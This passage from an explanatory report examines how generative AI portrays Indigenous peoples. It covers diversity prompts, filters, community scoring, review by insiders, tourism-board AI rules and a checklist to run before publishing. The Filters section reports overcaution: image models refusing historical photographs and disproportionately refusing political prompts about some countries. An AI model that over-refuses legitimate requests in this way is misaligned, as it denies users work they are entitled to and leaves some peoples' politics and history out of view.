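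*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how diversity instructions affect the accuracy of images of 756 groups from historical events. The instructions lowered accuracy by 11 per cent on average. For DALL-E 3, accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.9 per cent to about 56.5 per cent. When a language model first looked up the facts on Wikipedia and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to about 69 per cent, higher than with no diversity instruction.

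That repair may not carry over to Indigenous peoples. The program that checked the pictures sorted faces into seven racial groups, none of them Indigenous, so it couldn't have detected that Māori people were missing. Race is also the wrong thing to vary in a picture of one people. A rule that added outsiders to every scene in Ilvara would replace some of the villagers but keep the thatched roofs. Varying jobs, clothes and houses in proportions that villagers recognise would help more.

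### Filters

A filter that blocks prompts or finished pictures can stop an insult from reaching anyone, but Hellmann argues that it can also erase uncomfortable truths, such as colonial violence. A filter that reacts to soldiers, fire and wounded Māori may not distinguish a picture that mocks the victims from one that explains what happened to them. If it blocked both, only pictures like the golden valley and the dignified portrait would remain.

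Hellmann doesn't measure how often this happens, but other studies suggest the worry is reasonable. Midjourney's filter rejected about a quarter of the human-zoo photographs. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 disproportionately refused political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, even after repeated attempts. The refusals were few (152 and 105 of 8,960 prompts, respectively), and Imagen 4 refused none. But if a model draws a people's festivals and refuses to draw their protests, its images will make them look as if they have no politics.

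Blocking some of these pictures may still be justified. An invented photograph of a massacre could circulate as evidence and, once exposed, help people who deny that the real massacre happened. Blocking it doesn't remove genuine photographs from archives, and a refusal that pointed the user to those archives would do less to hide the past than one that gave no reason.

Communities could also set the standard for filtering generated images. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with organisations of blind people in Kenya and of people of short stature in Kenya and the United States. Each community collected photographs showing how it wanted to appear. Its chosen representative then rated about 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model to predict those ratings. The models matched the communities'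 ratings significantly better than standard scores did and also worked as filters.

Rating 300 pictures at two minutes each takes ten hours, though building the library takes much longer. One community supplied fewer ratings, and its model was unreliable. The researchers had also removed pictures with deformed bodies to spare the raters, so the filters may not catch such pictures.

Hellmann's objection applies here too. The Kenyan blind organisation wanted pictures of blind people in education and work, partly to counter the belief that schooling them is pointless. That is a good choice for a campaign, but selecting pictures the same way for a news story about blind people who can't find work could exclude an accurate one.

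### Review by insiders and the rules of tourism bodies

Insiders can catch errors that the other remedies miss if they see a portrayal while someone can still change it. In the earlier example, a villager with a 0.8 chance of spotting each of three errors has a 51 per cent chance of finding all three. A second villager who reads independently raises that to (1 − 0.2²)³, or about 88 per cent. The gain is smaller if the two know the same things, so a publisher should choose reviewers with different knowledge. None of the studies here measured how many errors such a review removes in practice.

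Travel companies had this advice before generative AI. A 2018 Planeterra guide, reviewed by leaders of several Indigenous tourism associations, recommends letting communities approve images and text about their cultural assets, according to TravelPulse's *How Tourism and Indigenous Cultures Can Coexist*. The Sámi Parliament in Finland also adopted principles in 2018 for outsiders who market Sámi culture. According to Radio Canada International's *How not to promote Arctic tourism*, they call for consent before photographing Sámi people in everyday life and oppose using them as exotic props. A company that generates an image of a Sámi herder photographs nobody, so it could claim to respect the consent rule while still using Sámi people as exotic props.

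Two Canadian tourism agencies have written rules specifically about AI, both updated in May 2026.

| | Destination BC | Destination Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | Tourism businesses, as advice | Its own staff and contractors |
| Pictures | Never use AI to represent the real people, places or cultural experiences on sale; don't invent traditional dress or art | AI may extend unimportant background but must leave the main subject unaltered |
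| Text | Write it yourself, use AI to edit, and check First Nations' names on official websites | AI may draft text, and staff check it for errors and stereotypes |
| Disclosure | Consider it for substantial AI content | Required where AI materially influenced the content |
| Indigenous peoples | Seek members' views whenever possible and ask "Is this our story to tell" | Not mentioned |

Neither Destination BC's advice nor Destination Ontario's rules require a community's approval. Destination BC's advice addresses the known failures better, but businesses can ignore it. Destination Ontario's staff must keep records of prompts and outputs, which would help to trace a mistake, and they can be disciplined for breaking the rules.

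No Indigenous tourism association seems to have published a rule on AI content, and some use AI themselves. In an interview with the Tourism AI Network, Chapman Shaw of Indigenous Tourism British Columbia discussed how its teams use AI for marketing content and meeting notes. A general ban on AI portrayals of Indigenous peoples would therefore also restrict Indigenous organisations.

A company can instead restrict only its own use of AI. The Canadian telecommunications firm Telus promises in its *Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Image Generation* not to use AI to create or replicate Indigenous peoples' art or imagery. The promise covers only what Telus generates, and its chief data and trust officer told BNN Bloomberg that the company can't be certain that outside models weren't trained on Indigenous art.

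### Checks before publication

Someone about to publish a portrayal can avoid many of these failures by working in this order:

1. **Look for the community's own material.** If members have a suitable photograph or text and agree to its use, publish that and generate nothing. This avoids the invented body markings on Adobe Stock.
2. **Name the people, place and period.** A broad prompt apparently put a Native American-style headband on an Indigenous Australian.
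3. **Ask what is restricted.** Leave out designs, songs and stories that the community hasn't agreed to share, since an outsider can't tell a sacred marking from an ordinary one.
4. **Write the prompt from members' accounts.** Include ordinary facts, and read the rewritten prompt if the product shows it, because hidden rewriting has added sombreros and pyramids.
5. **Check names, words and dates outside the chatbot.** The Plains Cree book translated "beaver" as "time".
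6. **Compare the result with the full list of facts.** This would catch the omissions in the second Ilvara text.
7. **Make a dozen pictures and view them together.** One sombrero may be chance, but twelve are a pattern.
8. **Show the result to at least two members who know the subject, and pay them.** Swiss reviewers differed over lederhosen, so nationality alone isn't enough. If no suitable reviewer is available, or the reviewers object, use a plain factual text or a licensed photograph instead.
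9. **Say how the portrayal was made, and leave corrections visible.** Bush Legend's pages deleted them.
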